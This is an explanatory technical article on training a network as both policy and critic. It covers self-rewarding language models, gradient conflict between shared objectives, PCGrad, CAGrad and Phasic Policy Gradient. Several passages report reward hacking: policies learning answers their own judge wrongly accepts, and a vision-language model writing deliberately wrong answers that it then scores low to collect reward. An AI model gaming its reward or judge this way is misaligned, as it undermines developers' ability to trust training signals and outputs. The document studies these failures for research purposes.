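# Interference when one network acts as both policy and its own critic

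## What does it mean for one network to be both policy and critic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, computes a single number for how bad the output was (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Many tasks, such as choosing the next move in a video game or giving advice on a rental dispute, have no known right output to compare against. Reinforcement learning handles these tasks by running the network, scoring its output, and making high-scoring behaviour more probable.

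The policy is the network when it produces actions or answers. Formally, it is a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over outputs $a$ in a situation $s$. The critic is whatever evaluates the policy's output during training. If the same weights are used for both jobs, training that changes them for one job can also alter the other, and researchers loosely call this interference.

Critics differ in what they contribute. A value function outputs a number predicting future reward, or, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, long-term usefulness. The reward itself comes from elsewhere, for instance from the game's score, and the value function supplies the expectation to compare it with. The difference is the advantage, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

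$$A(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ discounts the future. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than expected, so training makes it more probable. A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate an answer, and its score is the reward. People call it a verifier when the question is whether the answer is correct. When a model computes its training reward by judging its own outputs, that reward is a self-reward.

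A bad judge is more dangerous than a bad value function. Lambert points out that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline depends on the situation and not on the action. A poor value function used only as a baseline therefore makes learning noisy, but the game's score still defines the goal. (In the formula above, $V$ also stands in for future reward, and there its errors can bias the update.) With a judge, the judge's score defines the goal, so its errors directly affect what the policy learns.

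### Four arrangements

The oldest way of sharing weights splits the network near its end:

```
game screen → shared layers → action probabilities   (policy)
                            → predicted reward       (value function)
```

The shared layers are called the trunk. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. When the policy and critic share a trunk, both outputs depend on the same weights, so training has to maximise one combined objective, $L^{\text{policy}} - c_1 L^{\text{value}} + c_2 S$, where $L^{\text{value}}$ is the squared error of the value prediction, $S$ is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are coefficients that a person must choose. Schulman and colleagues used two separate networks in their simulated-robot experiments,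 so $c_1$ was irrelevant. Sharing is nonetheless common, especially for agents that learn from images, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

A language model needs no second output, since a judgment is also text:

```
question + answering prompt          → language model      → answer
question + answer + judging prompt   → same language model → score
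```

Here the policy and critic share every weight and differ only in their input. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a judging prompt that gives an answer one point for each of five criteria it meets. Developers have since used this arrangement in production models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's technical report on its model family, the network that answers also serves as the reward model on tasks that a simple rule cannot check, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together.

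Freezing the judge keeps the convenience and cuts the link:

```
question → current model → answer → saved copy of the model → score
```

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which the policy and its judge start as the same network, Qwen3.5-9B, but training updates only the policy. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the question, the evidence and a proposed answer. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge replies "Yes" and 0 otherwise.

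In the last arrangement the two roles have had separate weights throughout training:

```
question → model A → answer → model B → score
```

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons between answers, freeze it, and train the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the reward model often starts as a copy of the language model it will score, plus one extra layer that outputs a number. So although the two models are separate and share no weights during training, they may well have the same blind spots.

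Some real systems fall between these categories. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant with a separate reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's latest outputs, mixing in 10% of older data, so the judge changes even though it shares no weights with the policy. *EvoLM* (2026) fixes the judge's weights but trains a generator that writes the judge's scoring criteria, so the same answer can receive a different score later in training.

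### How a judgment becomes a weight update

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big),$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the values of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred and the rejected answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. Each $d$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. In the original method people choose the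 winners. In the self-rewarding version the model does: Yuan and colleagues sample four answers, average three judgments of each, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, dropping ties.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses scores instead of pairs. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, the critic scores each, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

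$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts one answer out of four. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token (word fragment) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and training raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. GRPO limits the step size by clipping, as PPO does, and penalizes drift from a reference model. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

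Both methods use only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the judge starts scoring every answer half a point higher, the training signal stays the same, provided no score hits the maximum. The harm comes from changes in how the judge ranks the answers. Rising self-reward is therefore weak evidence of damage until someone checks the ranking.

In DPO, a network is its own critic in a different sense. Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". This reward is the policy's own probabilities rewritten. It involves no judging prompt and no separate judging skill that learning to answer could damage, so it is not self-reward in the sense used here.

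Neither method trains the judge to be lenient, because the scores enter as fixed numbers and no gradient runs back through the judgment that produced them. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) point out that when an image generator scores its own pictures using shared weights, the judge therefore changes only as a side effect of updates to the generator.

### Why share at all

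The most obvious reason to use one network for both roles is to save memory. For language models, PPO's value function is usually a separate copy of the model. Lambert counts three sets of weights for PPO (current policy, reference policy, value function) and two for GRPO, which drops the value function. A model that judges itself doesn't add another set. Self-judging can save little memory compared with a frozen judge, though, because many training runs already keep a frozen reference model that can do the judging. In image generation, self-judging can also save computation. Chen and Pan's judge, for example, scores the generator's internal representation without first rendering a picture.

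Sharing also saves developers from building a second model. A conventional reward model needs many human comparisons, while *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the joint design scores robustly with minimal human annotation, and attributes this to the model applying its own reasoning when it judges. This is a developer's account of its own design, and a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence. Frontier labs have another reason to share, since they may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

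The most ambitious reason for using one network in both roles is the hope that the judge will improve along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that human preference data may cap a reward model at human level and that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training. If judging is a form of instruction-following, training that improves instruction-following should also improve judging. Few such systems rely only on self-judgment, though. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many retain a supervised starting point, human-written prompts or a judging format designed by people, and it classifies them by the evidence that still anchors the judge.

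### Three effects under one word

When a self-judging system gets worse, "interference" can refer to any of three processes, and they call for different remedies.

Gradient conflict occurs when the two training objectives produce updates to the shared weights that have a negative dot product, so a small step that improves one role makes the other worse. It can happen only while both roles are being trained.

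Judge rewriting is a change in how the judge scores a fixed answer, caused by updates to weights it shares with the policy. It can happen even when training has only one objective. Yuan and colleagues' procedure includes examples of judging in the initial supervised stage, but later rounds train only on answers. The judging ability still changes in those rounds because it depends on the same weights. These changes can improve the judge, as hoped, or make it worse.

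Exploitation occurs when the policy finds answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. It can happen even if the judge is fixed and shares no weights with the policy, as long as the judge makes such errors on answers the policy can find.

| Arrangement | Gradient conflict | Judge rewriting | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk, policy and value outputs | Possible | Possible (the value prediction shifts) | Little, if the environment supplies the reward |
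| One language model, two prompts | Only if judging is also in training | Possible | Possible |
| Saved copy as judge | No | No | Possible |
| Two separate models | No | No | Possible |

To isolate gradient conflict, an experimenter trains the two roles together in one network and separately in two, then compares each role with its counterpart. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reason to expect a difference: one trunk must serve objectives whose gradients vary in scale and direction. Two networks have more weights than one, so the experimenter needs to match their sizes. The training labels for both roles should also come from outside the loop, because a model that trains on its own scores reintroduces the other two effects.

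Judge rewriting can be tested by comparing a live judge with a frozen copy. Chen and Pan did this with Scale-RAE, a model that both generates and interprets images. In every run, the policy trained the same set of added weights, called adapters. The judge used those adapters in the shared condition and only the original weights in the frozen condition. Final image quality alone cannot isolate the effect of rewriting, because the shared condition also suffers from exploitation, in which the policy finds the judge's weak spots. So before training, they assembled a fixed set of good and bad outputs for the same prompts, and they had the judge score that set at every checkpoint. The frozen judge's ranking accuracy stayed at 0.812, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. Exploitation cannot explain the drop, because the judge scored the same outputs each time.

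Exploitation should be measured by comparing a frozen copy with an external anchor, a label or score from a source that shares no weights with the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about grade-school mathematics, using a terse answer format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. Zhou identified wrong answers with an answer key the judge never saw, then measured how often the original, untrained judge accepted them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 0.65 before training to 0.89 after, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Because the judge was the same both times, the errors must have become more persuasive to it. As a control, Zhou used the answer key instead of the judge's verdict as the training reward, with the same algorithm and data, and the gap between the judge's pass rate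 and true accuracy shifted by less than 0.01.

An anchor is only useful for this if it stays out of the training loop. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested driving policies with a critic inside the loop and a sealed judge outside it. The critic decided whether each new policy replaced the old one. When the critic was trained on its own labels, its score exceeded the judge's by 0.095 at the first round. Training it on true labels narrowed the gap to 0.045. The self-labelled critic accepted one new policy in every run. In Boston, a city absent from the policies' training data, each accepted policy scored lower than the one it replaced.

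## When do two objectives trained on the same weights hurt each other?

Gradient conflict can appear in a single training step, and the arithmetic is short. Write $g_p$ for the gradient of the policy's loss and $g_j$ for the gradient of the judge's loss, both taken over the weights the two roles share. Gradient descent on the summed loss subtracts $\eta(g_p+g_j)$ from those weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, meaning for steps so small that each loss behaves like a straight slope, the judge's loss changes by

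$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, g_j\cdot(g_p+g_j) = -\eta\left(\|g_j\|^2 + g_j\cdot g_p\right).$$

The first term is the progress the judge would make alone. The second is the policy's contribution, which speeds the judge up if the dot product is positive and slows it down if it is negative. The judge gets worse only when the second term is negative and larger in size than the first, which happens when $\cos(g_p,g_j) < -\|g_j\|/\|g_p\|$. (The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1.) The same formula holds for the policy with $p$ and $j$ swapped. A negative dot product therefore slows both roles, but to first order it can make only the role with the shorter gradient worse.

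Suppose a network has two shared weights, and the policy's gradient is (2, 0) while the judge's is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and their lengths are 2 and $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is about −0.71. With learning rate $\eta$, a step on the policy's gradient alone would, to first order, lower the policy's loss by $4\eta$ and raise the judge's by $2\eta$. The sum of the gradients is (1, 1), which has a dot product of 2 with the policy's gradient and 0 with the judge's. A step on the sum therefore lowers the policy's loss by $2\eta$, half as much as before, and leaves the judge's loss unchanged.

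### Size, curvature and capacity

The change in the judge's loss depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their cosine. If the policy's gradient were twice as long, (4, 0), the cosine would still be −0.71, but the sum would be (3, 1) and the judge's loss would rise by $2\eta$.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict alone does little harm, because a small step down the summed gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect serious harm when three conditions hold at once: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss has high curvature. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along the step. It adds a term to the change in loss that grows with the square of the learning rate, so a first-order estimate, which assumes a constant slope, overstates the dominant role's gain and understates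 the harm to the other. If the judge's loss in the example has a curvature of 10 in every direction and $\eta = 0.1$, the step (1, 1) raises that loss by 0.1, although the first-order estimate was zero.

Limited capacity is a different problem because it affects where training can end up, not just how fast it gets there. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) analyzes this for linear networks in which several tasks share one layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best possible loss at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the best achievable outcomes form a Pareto front, where no task can improve without another getting worse. Hu and colleagues note that non-linear networks also avoid this competition if they are wide enough.

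The cosine between the two gradients can help distinguish a real trade-off from slow training, depending on when it is measured. At a minimum of the summed loss, the two gradients add up to zero, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A strongly negative cosine late in training can therefore indicate a real trade-off, which changing how the gradients are combined will not remove. Early in training, the same cosine may mean only that progress is slow.

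### Gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. Their method, PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves the gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. Otherwise it replaces each one by its projection off the other:

$$g_p' = g_p - \frac{g_p\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j, \qquad g_j' = g_j - \frac{g_j\cdot g_p}{\|g_p\|^2}\,g_p.$$

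In the example, $g_p'$ is (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1) and $g_j'$ is (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). A step using their sum, (1, 2), lowers the policy's loss by $2\eta$ and the judge's by $\eta$.

Part of this gain comes from a longer step, since PCGrad's update is about 1.6 times as long as the plain sum of the gradients. For a fixed length, no direction lowers the summed loss faster than the plain sum, because it is the gradient of that loss. Shrunk to the same length, PCGrad's update would lower the policy's loss by about $1.26\eta$ and the judge's by $0.63\eta$, trading some of the policy's progress for the judge's.

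Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. One network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger. Ordinary shared training learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the small set and 15 million more on the large one. Most of PCGrad's benefit disappeared when Yu and colleagues kept its change to the length of each step but restored the original direction, so the change in direction mattered. They also tracked two of the tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Until the network began to solve the second task, most conflicting steps combined strong conflict with unequal lengths. Such steps then became less common.

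PCGrad has a weakness, though. It can stop at any point on the Pareto front, and where it stops depends on where training began. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, addressed this with CAGrad. Starting from the average gradient $g_0$, it looks for the update $d$ that does the most for whichever task gains least, without straying far from $g_0$:

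$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

With $c=0$, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. For any $c$ below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss (a point where its gradient is zero). In the two-weight example with $c=0.5$, CAGrad changes the average gradient from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), which lowers both losses equally. The table shows double this update to make it comparable with the sums.

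| Update | Direction | Same step as a weighted sum | Fall in policy loss | Fall in judge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 1 × policy + 1 × judge | $2\eta$ | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 1.5 × policy + 2 × judge | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| CAGrad, doubled | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 × policy + 1.5 × judge | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |

On the ten Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 0.49 for plain shared training, 0.72 for PCGrad, 0.83 for CAGrad and 0.90 for a separate network per task. On the fifty tasks the rates were 0.36, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.74, in the same order, so even CAGrad closed less than half the gap between plain shared training and separate networks. Yu and colleagues, however, had reported that PCGrad solved all ten tasks. Results on this benchmark evidently depend heavily on the set-up, which the next papers emphasized.

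### The case for a weighted sum

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the task losses. This is the main objection to gradient surgery, and the third column of the table illustrates it: the right loss weights would give the same step without any projection. In the example, any update that weights the judge between one and two times as heavily as the policy helps both. PCGrad does adjust the weights at every step, so its practical value depends on how much that flexibility helps.

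Kurin and colleagues found little benefit from special optimizers for training on several objectives. They compared several of these optimizers with a plain unweighted sum of the objectives on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World. On Meta-World they stabilized the plain sum with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights and more consistent reward scaling. No special optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50-task set, one run of the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week for an average success rate only slightly higher. Their explanation is that the special optimizers mostly act as regularizers, which reduce overfitting. On a dataset of face attributes, they delayed overfitting much as a weight penalty does. One method, which randomly masks conflicting gradient entries, did about as well when it masked entries regardless of conflict.

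Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90% to trace the trade-off front that fixed weights can reach. Every special optimizer only matched that front. In most runs, the task weights implied by these optimizers barely changed during training. The paper also shows that a poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look good. When the search covered only three learning rates, the choice of those three changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Making the model deeper did move the front, improving both languages at once, as one would expect if the tasks were competing for capacity.

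Hu and colleagues show theoretically that in a linear model, when tasks outnumber shared units, a weighted sum can miss some points on the Pareto front, especially the balanced ones. In their example, three tasks share one unit, and no choice of weights reaches the balanced outcome, which lies in a valley between curved surfaces. This matters less for a policy and its judge, because there are only two roles. With two tasks and one shared unit in the same model, the achievable pairs of scores trace an ellipse, and some choice of weights reaches each point on its outer edge. Large neural networks are not linear, so this result is reassuring but may not carry over to them.

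*AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums of the losses matched or beat the special optimizers. It identifies finding good loss weights without much compute as the main open problem, since the usual search needs several full training runs. Those runs take far more compute for a large language model than for the networks studied in 2022.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute to reinforcement learning on language models in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, with rewards based on an answer key, and on open-ended chat, with rewards from a separate reward model. They applied PCGrad to each module of the network separately, because the dot product of the two tasks' gradients over the whole network is the sum of the dot products for each module. If one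 module contributes +3 and another −2, the total is +1, and ordinary PCGrad does not correct the conflict in the second module. If the total is negative, ordinary PCGrad also alters modules in which the tasks agree.

| Average score over all benchmarks | Equal mixture | Ordinary PCGrad | Per-module PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |

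Surgery helped here, and the ordinary kind supplied most of the gain. But the baseline was an equal mixture of mathematics and chat prompts, and Xin and colleagues objected that equal weights are a weak baseline. Cai and colleagues did try 1:9 and 9:1 mixtures without surgery on Qwen, and both fell short of models trained on a single domain, but three ratios cover few of the possible mixtures. The gains were also mostly in chat. With the per-module method, Qwen's chat average rose from 38.0 to 50.6 and its mathematics average from 58.9 to 60.0, while Llama's mathematics average fell from 34.1 to 33.5. On Llama, at least, some of the improvement may have come from shifting weight towards chat, which a better mixture could also have done.

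### What counts as a small cosine

In the two-weight example, a cosine of −0.71 clearly shows a conflict. In a real network, the cosines are tiny and hard to interpret. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.001 for a million weights and 0.0001 for a hundred million. Sampling noise also shrinks the measured cosine. A small-batch gradient is the true gradient plus noise, and the noise in two batches is unrelated, so it lengthens both vectors while adding almost nothing to their dot product. A measured cosine near zero may mean that the objectives are unrelated, or that they conflict but noise has shrunk the cosine.

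The cosine similarity between gradients from two batches of the same task can be measured to indicate how much signal remains despite the noise. Without noise, it would be close to 1.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, used this baseline on Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and generates images with the same language-model backbone. They computed DPO gradients for both tasks over 200 small batches. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0001. Between batches of the same task, it was significantly higher, at 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for generation. Rao and Rachuri conclude that the two objectives really are close to orthogonal, so they neither help nor hinder each other to first order.

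Their numbers allow a rough correction for noise. Dividing the between-task cosine by the geometric mean of the within-task ones gives

$$\frac{-0.0001}{\sqrt{0.040\times 0.006}}\approx -0.006,$$

with an uncertainty of a few hundredths, given the spread across batches. The conclusion survives for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model is less clear. Its mean cosine was −0.003, and about 80% of batches came out negative, which Rao and Rachuri describe as mild conflict. If the larger model's baselines carried over, the corrected value would be about −0.2, which is no longer negligible.

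Rao and Rachuri attribute the interference to the size of the gradients rather than their direction. Generation gradients were 11 to 14 times as long as understanding gradients, largely because an image takes 576 tokens and a text answer only 30 to 100. Under plain gradient descent this would not matter, since an orthogonal gradient of any length leaves the other objective's contribution to the step unchanged. But common optimizers cap or rescale the total step, so the longer gradient makes up most of it and the shorter one's contribution shrinks.

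The training results only partly support this explanation. Training on understanding alone raised the score for answering questions about images by 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 6, but joint training with equal weights eliminated this gain. Three ways of balancing the gradient sizes improved the score by 0.01 to 0.04, but none of these improvements was statistically significant. Balancing should have recovered much more than a sixth of the original gain if imbalance were the only cause. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of gradients, didn't help either, as expected when the gradients hardly conflict.

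This near-orthogonality is also weak evidence about pairs of objectives that the model can learn, because the model learned almost nothing from the image preferences. The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, its value when the model has no preference between the two answers. Training on generation alone lowered it only to 0.691, so the generation gradients were mostly noise.

### Does alignment predict who benefits?

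A gradient cosine would be most useful if developers could measure it before training and use it to predict whether sharing weights will help. Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OmniTaskonomy* on BAGEL, another model that both interprets and generates images. They trained copies of it on 19 image-generation tasks, such as predicting depth or reassembling a shuffled picture, and then on the same set of text-based questions about images. For each kind of question, they compared the copies' accuracy with that of a copy that had skipped the generation stage. They also measured how well the gradients of each generation task aligned with those of each understanding skill in the original model.

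Across 133 pairs of a generation task and an understanding skill, alignment and benefit had a correlation of 0.529, so alignment accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in benefit. After averaging over generation tasks, the correlation across the seven skills was 0.795, but with only seven points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. The 133 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 19 tasks and seven skills.

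Ge and colleagues measured alignment only in the normalization weights of the model's understanding branch. These weights rescale signals between layers and are far fewer than other kinds of weights. They chose them because matched tasks, which share a picture and problem but differ in the form of answer, had aligned most strongly there. Cai and colleagues also found normalization weights important, since performance in both mathematics and chat dropped sharply when they left these weights out of the surgery. A cosine taken over the whole network can hide a signal confined to such a small part of it.

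*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), however, reports only a low correlation between gradient conflict during training and final performance, and that larger models often gained more from joint training. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) offers a possible reason. Conflict predictably made it harder to reduce the training loss, but it was unclear whether this carried over to performance on new examples. Ge and colleagues also measured something different, because they trained on one task after the other. Their correlation concerns whether the first stage prepares the model for the second, not whether two objectives interfere when a model trains on both at once.

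Gradient comparisons may also depend on the choice of inputs. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, predicted several properties of the same molecules and found that gradient similarity correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of joint training. They argue that gradient comparisons are meaningful only if the tasks share roughly 30 to 40% of their training examples, because gradients from different inputs also reflect differences between the inputs. This threshold looks too sharp. It comes from artificially splitting one dataset, and another of their datasets, with about 20% overlap on average, still showed a correlation of 0.67 between gradient similarity and the measured relationship between tasks. They attribute this to the task pairs in that dataset that overlap more. Comparing gradients on the same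 inputs is still sensible, and it is easy to do for answering and judging because a judging prompt contains the question and an answer to it.

### Answering against judging

A non-exhaustive literature search found no paper that reports the gradient cosine between answering and judging in a single language model, so it is unknown whether the two roles conflict in this sense. Janus-Pro's near-zero cosine and the conflicts between mathematics and chat cannot replace that measurement.

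The closest work found, *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), asserts that the two objectives conflict but does not measure the angle between their gradients. It trains one model to answer a question about an image and then score its own answer. The simplest scheme adds a reward for a correct answer to a reward for an accurate score and applies the total to the whole output. With this scheme, the model learned to write an obviously wrong answer and give it a very low score, which still earned a high total reward. The paper instead computes two separate advantages, one that trains only the answer's tokens and one that trains only the score's tokens.

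This fixes a credit assignment problem, because an accurate score no longer rewards the bad answer before it. The gradients can still conflict, although the paper says that this is resolved too. The token masks determine which reward trains which tokens, but both sets of tokens still contribute gradients to the same weights, and the dot product of those gradients can be negative.

The relative size of the two gradients may be easier to guess than the angle between them. Cai and colleagues' training objective gives every token in a batch equal weight. If a model trained this way on equal numbers of 500-token answers and 5-token verdicts, the verdicts would make up about 1% of the tokens. The judging gradient would then probably be the smaller one, so if the two conflicted, judging would be the role that could get worse. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict would narrow the gap,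 as would a higher weight on the judging loss.

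## What did reinforcement learning find when policy and value function shared a network?

Researchers have tested weight sharing between a policy and its value function much more directly than between answering and judging. They trained agents with one network and with two, then compared the scores. Sharing helped in some settings and hurt in others. Some of the harm appeared only when agents played game levels they had not trained on, so gradient angles can't reveal it.

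### The shared loss

Written out in full, the combined objective that Schulman and colleagues gave for shared networks is the average over time steps $t$ of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big) \;-\; c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 \;+\; c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t).$$

In the first term, which trains the policy, $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action taken, and $\rho_t$ is that action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't increase this term any further. The bonus $S$ is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The value function's targets $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ stay fixed during the update, as the textbook *Optimization,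 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also specifies, so only the predictions move.

In a shared trunk, every weight receives the policy's gradient plus $c_1$ times the value function's. The trunk therefore learns almost entirely from the policy term when $c_1$ is tiny and from the value term when it is huge. With two networks, no weight appears in both terms, so $c_1$ only rescales the value network's gradient. That acts like a change in learning rate, and optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the gradient's recent size, cancel most of it.

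*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) therefore varied this coefficient only for agents with shared layers, trying five values from 0.001 to 100. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) instead adjusted it during training to keep the ratio of the two gradients' lengths roughly constant, but this made little difference in the small environments tested.

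### Acting and predicting need different features

A policy needs features that distinguish good actions from bad ones, while a value function needs features that predict return, the total discounted reward still to come. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the difference with Ninja, one of 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark. Procgen generates levels from random seeds, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

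Two Ninja levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two opening states are about 9.76 and 9.51. The scenes are otherwise equivalent, so the network can predict this difference only by recognizing the level, for instance from its background. If the policy uses the same features, its choices can also come to depend on background colour, which is useless or harmful on a new level.

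*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, earns a reward for each part it correctly accepts or rejects, and has to stop early if it accepts a defective one. The best policy depends only on whether the current part is defective. Its value function depends on how many parts are left, since a perfect inspector earns the same reward for a good part as for a bad one. An agent whose features contained only the number of remaining parts could do no better than reject everything.

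Real networks keep much more than the minimum information, so one trunk can often serve both roles. But the example shows why a small trunk might have to sacrifice one of them. It also shows that a value gradient can point the same way as the policy gradient on the training levels and still add features that hurt performance on new levels. The dot product of the two gradients would not reveal this problem.

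### Phasic Policy Gradient

Using two networks to avoid interference can deprive the policy of useful features. The policy's gradient is noisy and often sparse, so a network trained on it alone has difficulty learning to interpret images from scratch. The value function's gradient is denser. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) ran PPO on Procgen and found that it did far worse with separate networks than with a shared one. Raileanu and Fergus note that the version with separate networks made no visible progress on many of the games.

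Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) tries to keep the useful features while avoiding simultaneous updates. It has a policy network and a separate value network, and the policy network also has a second output, the auxiliary value head, that predicts return. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent plays and PPO updates the policy network, while the value network trains on its own loss. The agent repeats this 32 times and stores the observations and value targets.
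2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict the stored value targets through its auxiliary head, in six passes over the data. The value network gets extra training too.

The auxiliary phase minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big],$$

averaged over the stored data. $V_{\theta_\pi}$ is the auxiliary head's prediction, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the phase began. The KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved since then. This distillation term lets the trunk absorb features that predict value while the policy's behaviour stays nearly the same. PPG uses the auxiliary head only to train the trunk, and takes its advantage estimates from the separate value network.

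Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps per game and found that PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. They had tuned PPO's loss weight $c_1$ and its number of passes over the data, so a badly chosen weight can't explain the result. The main objection to gradient surgery, that a better-weighted sum of the losses often did just as well, therefore doesn't apply here. Raileanu and Fergus later compared the two methods using 25 million steps and 200 training levels per game. PPG scored about 45% higher than PPO on the training levels and 52% higher on the full range of levels.

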